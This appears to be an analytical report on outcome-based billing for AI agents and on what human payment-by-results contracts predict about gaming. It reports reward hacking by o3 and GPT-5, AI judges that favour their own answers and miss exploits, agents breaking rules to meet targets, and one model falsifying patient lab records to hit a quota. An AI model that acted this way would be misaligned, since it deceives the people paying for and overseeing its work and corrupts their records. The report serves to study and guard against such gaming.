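Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin, charges businesses $0.99 for each case resolved by its AI agent, also called Fin. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Zendesk and Salesforce treat silent customers differently.

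| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per resolution | $0.99 | No public rate | $2 |
| When a silent customer's case closes | After 24 hours, if the shop uses another company's helpdesk software | After 72 hours | After a two-hour chat session or a ten-minute call |
| Does the shop pay if the customer just leaves? | Yes, if Fin had given an answer | Only if an AI model judges that the agent resolved the request | Yes, after at least two turns of messages |
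| What decides | Fixed rules | Zendesk's AI model | Fixed rules |
| What the shop can inspect | Each billed conversation | A table of billed tickets | A report and transcripts, if it disputes a charge |

Under Fin's terms, the shop pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer reads the answer and gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. The shop doesn't pay if Fin's last message was a question, and it gets a refund if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The terms list no refund for a customer who opens a new conversation or telephones instead.

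One clause is harder to defend. Some shops have Fin collect details before it passes a customer to a member of staff. Sher writes that the shop still pays if a customer asks for a person, Fin asks for those details, and the customer stops replying. Elsewhere on the same page, Sher writes that there is no charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human. The equivalent page for shops that use Fin with other helpdesk software has no such exception.

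Salesforce began charging by resolution in July 2026. Its launch announcement promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", according to Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*. A Salesforce executive later gave Martin the exact rule, reported in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without going to a human or give explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce sees only the conversation, so a customer who meets these conditions counts as a success even if they leave dissatisfied and buy from a competitor.

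Zendesk changed its terms on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model now checks the conversation to see whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls a conversation that passes a "verified resolution" and one that fails a "contained resolution", and only verified resolutions use up the shop's allowance. According to Zendesk, the previous rules also included a 72-hour wait and an AI check, but that check tested whether the agent's response was relevant, which is easier to pass.

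Atlassian, which sells software for managing work, uses a similar method. Its *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and approval from the company's own AI judge for a case to count as resolved.

### What a looser definition is worth

The vendor pays for computing in every conversation but earns nothing from those the agent fails to resolve. Rike and Buchanan give the example of an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month at a cost of 10 cents each. If the shop pays $0.99 per resolution and the agent resolves 25% of conversations, the vendor makes a gross profit of $1,475. At 40%, it makes $2,960, because the additional 1,500 resolutions add revenue at no further cost.

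The vendor can earn that money by improving the agent. Intercom expected to spend $1.21 on each resolution when it set its price at $0.99, and its chief AI officer said the resolution rate later rose from about 35% to 65%. But the vendor also defines what counts as a resolution, and it earns as much from a dissatisfied customer who leaves quietly as from a satisfied one.

Suppose the agent handles 100 conversations. It solves 50 problems, 20 customers give up in silence, and 30 ask for a person. Under a rule that counts silence as success, the shop pays $69.30 for 70 resolutions, including $19.80 for the 20 customers who gave up. If the vendor makes the option to ask for a person slightly harder to find, ten of those 30 customers may give up too. The bill would then rise by $9.90, although the agent would have solved no more problems.

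An AI check reduces this reward but adds another setting that the vendor controls. If the agent helped 80 of 100 silent customers, a strict judge that approves 90% of the real successes and 20% of the failures would produce 76 charges, four of them wrong. A lenient judge that approves 95% of the successes and 50% of the failures would produce 86 charges, ten of them wrong. A shop that sees only the total can't tell whether an increase came from a better agent or a more lenient judge.

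The incentive to game is stronger in Fin's sales service. The shop defines what makes a prospect worth pursuing and Fin applies that definition, earning $9.99 for each prospect it qualifies and $0.99 for each it rejects. Sher counts sending a prospect to a self-service sign-up page as a qualification, so Fin can earn the higher fee even if the prospect never buys anything or talks to the sales team.

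Buyers and their customers can also game these terms. Martin notes that someone could repeatedly use a Salesforce agent and claim to be dissatisfied, leaving Salesforce with the computing costs and no fee. If a staff reply cancelled the charge, a shop might also gain by having its staff reply in conversations that the agent had already settled.

Intercom briefly told customers that a staff reply would cancel the charge. An executive presented this change on 21 May 2025, and bosbeest (2025) welcomed it on Intercom's community forum in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. An Intercom employee replied that the presentation had been wrong and that a shop still pays unless its customer asks for more help. That rule still applies under the current terms, even when a staff member closes the conversation by hand.

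### Contesting a charge

All three vendors offer buyers records to inspect. Sher explains where to find every conversation behind a charge, and Zendesk (2026) added a table of the tickets it counts as automated resolutions. Salesforce told Martin that in a dispute it can supply session counts and full transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. Those records would establish whether a customer stayed silent for long enough, but not whether the agent helped.

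Fin's and Zendesk's published terms are vaguer about what happens when a buyer reads a transcript and disagrees that the case was resolved. Zendesk's *Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage* said that Zendesk had found and corrected errors in its usage counts, that no invoices had been affected, and that customers with questions should contact support. *Zendesk AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026) found no outside audit of Zendesk's judging model, no published accuracy rate and no documented way to dispute a verdict. Díaz writes for a competitor and says so, but Zendesk could easily answer the criticism by publishing an error rate.

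In a press release, Zendesk describes each charge as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". The evaluation model is separate from the agent that did the work, but Zendesk owns both and sends the bill. This arrangement is closer to the councils' internal audits in the Troubled Families programme than to the outside assessors at Peterborough prison.

Mansfield, who advises companies on software purchases, tells Salesforce's customers to put the definition of a resolution in the order form, with examples from their own business. He also wants the form to cover billing checks, disputes and what happens if the reported resolution rate doesn't match the buyer's experience. A large customer may get such terms, but a small shop paying 99 cents per resolution probably has to accept the standard ones.

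### Opportunity for gaming, but little evidence of it

No sound source documents a vendor gaming per-resolution billing. The published terms show the opportunity, and the other evidence is mostly complaints. In the most detailed one, bosbeest reviewed four weeks of tickets at one company. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved nine of the 16. That would leave seven real resolutions, or 17.5% of the 40, although the post gives 12.5%. One unhappy customer's review of 16 tickets can't establish how often Fin overcounts. It also can't show that the overcounting was deliberate, because a crude rule adopted in good faith would produce the same errors.

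Researchers could measure the problem by asking a random sample of silent customers whether they got what they needed. Vendors and large buyers already have the transcripts and contact details to do this.

A reported success rate can rise without any change in the agent's work. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. If 50 of 100 conversations pass the AI check and another 15 are contained but fail it, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65%. This was not gaming, because Zendesk announced the change, applied the new definitions to up to two years of old data and didn't charge for the added conversations. But a manager who judges the agent by that rate will now see a better result that includes conversations that failed the check.

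OpenAI has begun to test the same kind of pricing. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a support request. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, the company had not announced the arrangement, and the customers, terms and prices were unknown. Luis A.'s *OpenAI cambia las reglas* (2026) says that nobody outside the deals knew how OpenAI and its customers decided whether a task had succeeded. Without those criteria, outsiders can't compare the trial with the other vendors' terms. In September, 界面's *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026) also said that the company was testing charges based on results, in a report on remarks by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

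In all these contracts, the vendor receives the money, not the AI agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that human workers respond to well-designed pay, while an AI agent's response to incentives depends on its training. They also point out that the provider has its own interests. The 99 cents may therefore not motivate a customer-service agent, but its vendor can still train or instruct it in ways that raise the number of charges.

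### Passing the test without doing the task

Programming offers better evidence about the agents themselves. Developers often grade a coding agent by running automated tests on its work, and they use similar tests to reward models during training. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting the test instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. This is gaming even when no one is paid, because the score rises without the result the developer wanted.

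METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for this behaviour in its own test runs. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported finding it in eight of OpenAI o3's 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a smaller set of AI research tasks. These are minimum figures, since METR could count only the cases it detected.

METR suggested that much of the gap arose because the model could usually see the code that calculated its score in the research tasks. But the two sets of tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing that code. The American training agencies also knew how they would be scored, down to exactly which day would count.

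The model's behaviour did not seem to come from misunderstanding what users wanted. When METR described such conduct to o3 and asked whether it matched the user's wishes, its answer was no every time. METR also found that, on one task where o3 often exploited the scoring, telling it to solve the problem in the intended way had little effect.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the behaviour without relying on anyone to spot it. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the agent had satisfied the tests instead of following the instructions. On one set of changed tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

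GPT-5's 76% rate comes from tasks that had no honest solution, so it does not show how often the model exploits ordinary tests. An agent that can solve a task honestly has less reason to look for another way to pass. GPT-5 was in a similar position to Work Programme contractors, whose targets for sick and disabled clients were out of reach.

Instructions worked much better here than in METR's test. On a set of short programming problems, stricter wording reduced the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the tests from over 90% to about 1%. On the longer tasks, Zhong and colleagues also gave models a way to stop and refer the problem to a person. In one version, this reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Evidently, many of the agents that had exploited the tests would report a problem when given an accepted way to do so.

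Restricting the agents' access to the tests also helped. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, exploitation almost disappeared, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Read-only access was a compromise that prevented tampering but still let an agent tailor its work to the cases it could see.

Newer models have replaced o3 and GPT-5, so these rates are a poor guide to how often today's agents exploit tests. The effect of the conditions is more likely to hold for them. In both studies, the same model behaved very differently depending on what it could see and, in *ImpossibleBench*, on what it could do when honest work would fail.

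### How far to trust an AI judge

If fixed tests are easy to exploit, a payer can ask another AI model to read the work. Zhong and colleagues had models review agents' attempts and flag those that had exploited the tests. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of such attempts on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the longer tasks, which are more like most paid programming work. The longer tasks involved changes across several files, and some agents gave plausible reasons for what they had done.

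An AI judge may also favour its own answers and those of related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. It used the human ratings to allow for differences in quality, because a judge that prefers its own answers may really have written better ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and they also favoured answers from other models in their respective families.

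Choosing a judge from a different company reduces that risk, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

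In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. A judge can therefore favour a contractor without recognising its work, because the judge would make the same mistakes.

Shared errors also make adding a second judge less useful. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 20% of bad work. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 4% of it. If the second judge makes the same mistake in half the cases where the first does, both approve 10%. A contractor that can practise against one judge may get even more bad work past both, because bad work that one approves is more likely to be approved by the other.

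## Which contract designs resisted gaming

A payer who can't fully trust the evaluator, whether a clinician or an AI judge, can still write a contract that reduces the gain from fooling the evaluator. Differences between the public programmes give some idea of which terms help.

| | Who chose the cases | Who controlled dates and records | Form of payment | Share of pay at risk | Comparison group used for payment | Gaming found |
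|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US job training | Agencies | Agencies, within a 90-day limit | Mostly thresholds | About 7% of budget on average | No, but targets allowed for client mix | Timing of exits, some creaming |
| Dutch welfare-to-work | Benefit agency, though firms could send clients back | Largely the benefit agency | Linear | About half, later all | No | More selection and probable parking of disabled clients under full payment |
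| Work Programme | Jobcentres | Contractors made claims, the department checked them | Linear after three or six months in work | 80% planned, 61% by March 2014 | No | Parking, judging by interviews and budgets |
| Maine | Clinics | Clinicians | Yearly review of indicators | No fixed share | No | Misreporting, possibly creaming |
| Delaware | Clinics | Clinics, with state audits | Thresholds in steps | From a 10% cut to a 6% bonus | No | Little sign of creaming, attendance records not tested |
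| Troubled Families | Councils | Councils, with spot checks | Threshold for each family | 20%, rising to 60% | No | Reports of rushed cases, little measured |
| Peterborough | Nobody, as every eligible man counted | Outside assessors | Threshold, then linear | All | Yes | None found, parking not tested |
| Doncaster | Nobody, as every released man counted | The ministry | Threshold | 10% | No, only the prison's 2009 rate | A hint that staff gave up on men who reoffended |

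Contractors mostly gamed whatever the contract let them control: exit dates in the American agencies, discharge forms in Maine, and the amount of help each client got in the Work Programme.

The share of pay at risk poorly predicts how much gaming researchers found. Gaming is best documented in the American case, where the awards were small. At Peterborough, all the pay depended on the result, and nobody found any gaming.

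### Programmes where few people looked

A lack of reported gaming is weak evidence that a contract design resisted it if nobody looked for gaming. Courty and Marschke had individual records and researchers in Maine had medical files, but nobody tested Delaware's attendance figures in this way. The programme Courty and Marschke studied and the one in Maine may therefore look worse than the others partly because researchers studied them more closely.

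Health care has the same problem. *Design and effects of outcome-based payment models in healthcare* (Vlaanderen, Tanke and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 88 articles on 12 schemes that paid hospitals or doctors partly for patients' health. In at least nine of the 12 schemes, the providers reported some or all of their own scores, but researchers had looked for gaming in only three of the 12.

The review found little sign of large-scale gaming in the three schemes for which it had evidence. American hospitals that faced penalties for readmissions did not seem to delay readmissions or keep out high-risk patients. British family doctors could exclude patients from their scores but seldom did, although some of the variation between practices looked suspicious. This is mildly reassuring about self-reported scores, at least where the payer adjusts for how ill the patients are. However, the readmission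 penalty was never more than 3% of the payment for a case, and the review had no evidence on whether gaming occurred in the other nine schemes.

### Designs ranked by strength of evidence

The table lists the designs with the best evidence first. "Measured effect" means that researchers estimated how contractors responded to the contract term itself. "Contrast" means only that programmes with and without the term had different results, and those programmes also differed in many other ways.

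| Design | What it is meant to limit | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or lower targets for harder groups | Creaming between groups | Measured effect |
| Some fixed pay where results are risky | Turning away hard clients | Measured effect, in one country |
| No yearly threshold | Timing of reports | Measured response to a threshold, but not to its removal |
| Records the contractor doesn't control | Misreporting | Measured misreporting without them, contrast for the remedy |
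| A comparison group | Paying for deadweight | Contrast between cases |
| Cases that the payer assigns | Creaming | Contrast between cases |
| Payment for steps an auditor can check | Misreporting | Contrast between two states |
| Payment for every result, not one yes-or-no result per person | Giving up on people after a first failure | Argument, with a hint from Doncaster |
| Minimum service standards | Parking | Expert opinion |

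### Terms with measured effects

Courty and colleagues found that American caseworkers enrolled more people from a group when its price rose. A German study suggests a similar effect. *Effective contracting of employment and health services* (Doyle, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024), a review by the research institute RAND Europe for the British government, describes the job-placement vouchers that Germany introduced in 2002. A private agency could cash a jobseeker's voucher only after placing her, and the voucher was worth more if she had been out of work for a long time. Private agencies were less likely than the public service to place the long-term unemployed both before and after the change, but the gap was much smaller with vouchers. Germany made other reforms to its employment services between 2003 and 2005, which may account for some of the improvement.

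Varying prices by group works only if the higher prices are high enough and the groups are narrow enough. The Work Programme met neither condition, so its results show the risk of setting prices badly more than they count against varying them.

The evidence for keeping some pay fixed comes from the Dutch contracts, where moving from half to full payment by results increased selection among disabled clients. But a fixed fee can also cause problems if the contractor earns it just by taking someone on. Doyle and colleagues describe a randomised trial in France in which private firms received 30% of the fee up front, 35% when the client started a job and 35% if the client was still employed six months later. After six months, the rate at which clients left unemployment for work was 4.2% higher than in a control group. The public employment service ran a similar programme and raised the rate by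 9.1%. The researchers attributed the private firms' weaker result to the upfront payment, which they said encouraged firms to enrol as many people as they could. The trial did not test this explanation directly, because it compared private firms with the public service rather than comparing two sizes of upfront fee.

In a 2013 National Audit Office survey, 42 of 81 British councils in the Troubled Families programme also said they had invested in services only as much as they needed to secure the fees for taking families on. A fixed payment for a specified service, such as a full assessment and six meetings, would protect the contractor from risk as well as those fees do, but would give it less reason to enrol families just to get paid.

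The American agencies' behaviour in June is good evidence that yearly thresholds encourage agencies to manipulate timing, but no one has measured the same agencies without them. Vlaanderen and colleagues report another drawback of thresholds in the British scheme for family doctors. Most of its quality measures stopped improving after two or three years, when many practices had passed the level that earned the maximum payment. A doctor who has reached the top threshold earns nothing more by treating the next patient well. Removing that threshold would restore the incentive, but the scheme would then pay for every small improvement, including those due to luck.

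### Independent records and comparison groups

Lu and Ma measured exaggeration in self-reports in Maine, which is good evidence that self-reporting can go wrong. The evidence that independent records solve the problem is less direct. Prison staff at Peterborough and Doncaster did not supply the reconviction data, and nobody has reported falsified results there, but nobody ran either scheme with self-reporting for comparison.

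Payers often leave it too late to work out how they will check results. The National Audit Office found that the Department for Work and Pensions had designed its payments and signed the Work Programme contracts before it had a reliable way to check claims that people had stayed in work. In some foreign aid projects, the contractor's figures are the only ones available.

Independent records do not remove deadweight, so the payer also needs something to compare the results with. The National Audit Office rates a control group as a strong comparator, an estimate of deadweight as moderate, and the situation before the scheme as weak. These ratings are expert judgement, but Doncaster illustrates the last one well, because most of the fall in reconvictions there came before the contract. The auditors also describe a British aid project in northern Uganda that compared clinics paid by results with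 clinics that received drugs and staff directly. This comparison tests whether paying by results works better than funding the same service another way, which a comparison with no service cannot do.

FitzGerald, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Contractual acrobatics*, looked for patterns across all 34 British social impact bonds completed by January 2021. They scored each contract on five features:

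- rules against choosing easy clients
- rules against neglecting hard ones
- how closely the paid results matched the policy's aim
- whether the parties could renegotiate targets
- whether the contract allowed for deadweight

They then looked for combinations of features that went with a contract paying out its maximum, which they took as a sign that the results might have been too easy to earn. They found four, and the lack of any estimate of deadweight was central to three of them.

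The method can't distinguish a lax contract from a successful service, since both may pay out in full. FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe gaming. The evidence for each of the two combinations that went with lower payments also comes from only one project. One of those projects, a loneliness service in Worcestershire, accepted referrals from almost anyone but measured results against a benchmark. From such cases, FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that a payer who estimates deadweight can set looser rules on who joins, which is sensible but has very little evidence to support it.

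Their account of the Innovation Fund, which supported teenagers at risk of dropping out of education and work, is more persuasive. Most of its projects earned their maximum payment. In one, the contractor could make up for a shortage of higher qualifications by delivering more improvements in school attendance, and the payer relied on self-reported data. A separate evaluation with a matched comparison group found that the fund had increased entry-level qualifications but reduced higher-level ones. Contractors had a financial reason to prefer quick results over these more valuable qualifications. However, the evaluation covered the whole fund, so it does not prove that letting this contractor substitute attendance for qualifications caused the loss.

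### Assigned cases, checkable steps and wider budgets

Doyle and colleagues report that Australia limited creaming (selecting the clients who are easiest to place in work) by forbidding contractors to refuse the people sent to them, though contractors may then turn to parking (neglecting the clients who are hardest to place). The ban may also not prevent creaming completely. Contractors in Flanders could not refuse referrals either, yet the private firms ended up with clients who had better job prospects than the non-profit organisations' clients did.

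The case for paying for checkable steps rests mainly on evidence from Delaware and Maine. One reason for caution is that in the 12 schemes Vlaanderen and colleagues studied, measures of what staff did, such as giving a recommended test, improved more than measures of patients' health. Death rates mostly did not change.

Tying payment to a few items can also draw attention away from the rest. In Maryland, hospitals faced a financial penalty for certain conditions that patients acquired during their stay. Other hospital-acquired conditions, which carried no penalty, became more common.

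Three American schemes tried to avoid this by making groups of providers responsible for the whole cost of a patient's care. The providers kept part of any savings and were also paid for good quality scores. All three schemes improved quality and slowed the growth of costs, whereas only five of the nine narrower schemes clearly improved quality. Wider budgets also make it harder to gain by shifting costs to another doctor in the same group. But the studies were mostly weak, with an average score of 11.7 out of 32 on a standard checklist, and nobody had looked for gaming in the three wider schemes. The results therefore support wider budgets as a way to improve care, but we can only infer that they protect against gaming.

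### What experts recommend

Doyle and colleagues drew on published research, 46 interviews and a workshop. They concluded that the literature can't be used to compare payment designs directly, for example one with more pay at risk and one with less. Much of their advice is therefore informed opinion about trade-offs.

Tying more of the payment to results may improve performance, but it encourages gaming and can push out small specialist subcontractors. Minimum standards, detailed specifications and different prices for different clients all limit gaming, but they leave contractors less freedom to try new methods. Closer monitoring protects clients but costs money. Some of the officials and contractors interviewed thought payment by results could not work if the payer interfered with the service, while others in both groups wanted the service specified in more detail.

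They also disagreed about what to prevent. One contractor defended placing job-ready people quickly because it freed staff time for everyone else, and objected only to ignoring the rest. An official pointed to limited evidence that employment services sometimes help clients who are easier to place more than they help others. If so, a ban on favouring those clients would be fairer but could reduce the total number of jobs that clients would not have found otherwise.

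A payer can also make the terms so strict that nobody signs. In 2012 the Ministry of Justice invited bids for a payment-by-results scheme at Leeds prison, after long discussions with potential bidders about risk. Five of the six potential bidders dropped out, and the ministry closed the competition. Koning and Heinrich note that some governments have gone back to fixed fees, or to doing the work themselves, after performance pay distorted the service.

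### How often a payer has to check

Auditing can work without checking every claim, as long as a false claim has a lower expected payoff than honest work. Suppose honest work costs the contractor c and earns a payment w. A contractor that claims payment without doing the work saves c. The payer catches a false claim with probability p and, if it catches one, withholds w and collects a penalty F.

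Honest work leaves the contractor w − c. A false claim brings in (1 − p)w − pF on average. Honesty pays better when

p(w + F) > c.

If a job pays $100 and costs the contractor $40 to do, and the only sanction is losing the fee, the payer must catch more than 40% of false claims to make them less profitable than doing the work. If the contractor also forfeits a $300 bond, catching just over 10% is enough. Sharma's protocol for AI agents sets bonds by the same condition, applied to a job that costs as much as it pays. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an agent that may submit misleading reasons for its actions, and also concludes that occasional, imperfect checks can be enough.

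The basic formula assumes that honest work always succeeds and that the payer never rejects it by mistake. If either assumption is false, the payer must catch more of the cheats.

| Share of false claims the payer must catch | No penalty | $300 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work always earns the fee | 40% | 10% |
| Payer wrongly rejects 5% of honest claims | 45% | 15% |
| Honest work succeeds only half the time | 90% | 22.5% |

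The last row helps explain why unrealistic targets are dangerous. A contractor that expects to fail half the time earns only $10 on average by working honestly, so it has much less to lose by making a false claim.

Wrongful rejections limit how large a bond can be. With a $300 bond, a payer who wrongly rejects 15% of honest claims wipes out the contractor's $60 profit, and honest contractors will stay away. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking whether a hired company trained an AI model as agreed, states that in general the payer can find a reward and deposit that make cheating unprofitable as long as the audit catches cheats more often than it rejects honest work.

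*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) limits that second error. The payer keeps a running score of the evidence that the provider's quality has fallen below the advertised level, and refuses payment only if the score passes a threshold of 1/α. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, and a provider that delivers the advertised quality has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, whenever the contract ends.

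The payer doesn't have to do all the checking. In *TAO* (2025), a system for verifying the output of neural networks, anyone can challenge a result by putting down a deposit. Challengers lose money if they are wrong, which discourages spam. The system also orders random audits. If the checks rarely fail, the two rates add up, so random audits of 6% of claims and challenges to another 4% of false ones would catch about 10% of false claims.

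The Work Programme limited the checking needed for its first job payments by applying the failure rate in a sample to all of a contractor's claims. Suppose a contractor makes 1,000 claims, 70 of them false, and the department checks 100. On average, it will find seven false claims and apply that 7% rate to all 1,000, withholding payment for 70. The contractor therefore gains nothing on average from false claims, even though the department checks only a tenth of all claims and charges no penalty. The deduction varies by chance with the sample, and contractors told Doyle and colleagues that such deductions made their income unpredictable. The later payments had no such rule, so the same 10% sample would have left the contractor with 90% of the money from false claims.

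All these calculations concern false claims, which are breaches. A contractor that games the terms can pass every audit because its claims are true, and most claims in the Troubled Families programme probably were. To catch gaming, the payer has to inspect something closer to what it wants, which usually costs more.

### Buying a second opinion only when it helps

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an inspection is worth paying for. In its example, a customer pays for answers from an expensive AI model but can't see whether the provider has used a cheaper one. The customer first gets a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer. The contract specifies which signals lead to a costly inspection, such as a human judgement, and what the provider earns in each case.

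Inspection can cost more than it is worth. In one example, the good model costs the provider $1 to run and gives the customer $2 of value, which leaves a gain of $1 to share. If the cheap signal carries no information and an inspection costs $1, the customer spends the entire gain on checking and does no better than if she had paid nothing and accepted the bad model.

A computer can easily find the best contract when the provider has only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the best contract needs to pay for at most one first signal and one inspection result. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Getting within a fixed proportion of the best result is also NP-hard.

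In theory, a customer who inspects at random can always save more by inspecting less often and raising the stakes, so no contract is best. Under the audit formula, a bond of $3,900 on the $100 job would lower the required detection rate to 1%, and a larger bond would lower it further. Saig and colleagues do not allow fines, so their customer offers ever larger rewards for passing ever rarer inspections. The cost of inspecting approaches zero, but the provider's pay comes to depend on a tiny chance of a huge reward, which no real provider would accept. They consider two realistic restrictions, that the customer can't commit in advance to how often she will inspect, or that an inspection can only reduce the payment. Under either one, a best contract exists, and random inspection still sometimes beats a fixed rule.

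They tested the idea on existing data from 805 questions, letting the provider choose among three OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and inspection meant having a person compare the answer with one from another model. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only the short answers, paying $0.47 for each one that won, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. These payments were enough to make the provider choose the most expensive model, GPT-4o, and left the customer with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

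In a second experiment, on software repairs, the customer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best policy was to run the extra eight after the model passed both of the first two. As tests became more expensive, it was better to run the extra ones only after two failures, and eventually not at all. Checking apparent successes is therefore not always the best use of an inspection budget, even though a payer would expect to find cheating there.

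Both tests were calculations from past results, and no provider had money at stake. In both, the provider's only decision was which model to run. A real provider could also tell its cheapest model to write shorter or longer answers, depending on which paid better. The 14% gain assumes that the provider won't do this, and that the customer has listed everything the provider might do.

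## What the record predicts for clauses between AI agents

Contractors in the public programmes gamed their contracts when some of their income depended on a result, they had discretion over cases, dates or effort, and the measure missed part of what the payer wanted. An AI agent can work under the same conditions, and it will probably game its performance clause too if its choices respond to pay. Whether they do needs separate evidence, because the record covers only human contractors.

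### Do agents respond to pay?

Mentioning a reward seems to do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on 60 tasks of the kind people give a personal assistant, in 240 runs. Mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. A trial this size could miss a modest effect, and mentioning a bonus may not have the same effect as paying one. Still, the result is a reason to examine who decides how much computing each task gets.

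Explicit payoffs matter more. In Malenfant's experiment, three models began checking for danger at almost exactly the point where checking became worthwhile, while Fable 5 checked even at a loss. Fable's partner in that test was a script. In the full game between two agents, Fable checked 56% of the time when a check deducted no points, 6% when it deducted 0.15 points and never when it deducted 0.40. A model that ignores payoffs in one setting may follow them closely in another.

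Targets can have a similar effect when no money changes hands. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs where a performance target conflicted with a rule. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Ordering the models to reach the target, instead of just stating it, raised Grok's rate from 56% to 69% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 25% to 17.5%.

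Part of the case for treating agents as profit-seekers is that the firms supplying them seek profit. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to Claude Code, a programming agent that got worse at complex engineering after its makers let it decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. Those changes cut computing costs but also gave users faster answers, so we can't infer the makers' motive from them.

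Unofficial resellers provide stronger evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to supply well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The tests can't prove intent, and firms with a reputation to protect may behave better.

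Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for different owners. For now, the record of human contracts is probably a better guide to what the firm behind an agent decides, such as which model to run and when to give up, than to what the model itself will do.

### Nine predictions and how to test them

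| Prediction | Compared with human contractors | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents park hard requests under a flat price | Carries over | In a randomised trial, contractors spend less computing on hard requests under a flat price than under graded prices | They spend the same under both |
| Contractors manipulate records they control | Carries over | Claims exceed audited results mainly in jobs where the contractor can edit the records | The gap is the same when it can't |
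| Cheap measurement limits gaming | Gaming weakens | Routine scores still track a costly check after pay depends on them | The correlation falls |
| Full logs limit breach | Gaming weakens | Contractors break fewer rules when they know the payer holds the logs | They break as many |
| Finer prices limit parking | Gaming weakens | Contractors stop neglecting particular requests | They sort requests again within each price |
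| Frequent revision limits gaming | Gaming weakens | Payers close loopholes faster than new ones appear | New ones appear faster |
| Copies of a model game together | New | Under the same clause, nearly all copies exploit a gap or nearly none do | Copies vary as much as different models |
| A judge favours a contractor that runs on its own model | New | False approvals rise when the models match, after allowing for lenient judges and weak contractors | Matching makes no difference |
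| Agents exploit loopholes that drafters miss | New | Paid agents use planted loopholes that the payer's own search overlooked | The payer finds them first, or agents leave them alone |

### Parking and control of records

The break-even calculation behind parking is the same for an AI agent as for a job agency. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that receives a share of the result's value and chooses which AI model to use. The agent switches to the better model once its share passes a threshold, so a low share can leave it using the cheaper one even when the payer would gain from the switch.

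*API-TAIL* (2026) gives payers a way to test whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, using only the text the provider returns. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider swapped models on a tenth of requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 settings. A payer could run the test separately on easy and hard requests, though it might miss a provider that kept the advertised model but set it to reason less.

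One of Li and colleagues' scenarios resembles the discharge forms in Maine. An agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. The agent could edit the files, and one model, Minimax-M2.7, called the 25 results data entry errors and overwrote them. This was falsification, a plain breach. The scenario shows that an agent may use its access this way, but it didn't vary who could edit the files, so it can't show how much the access matters.

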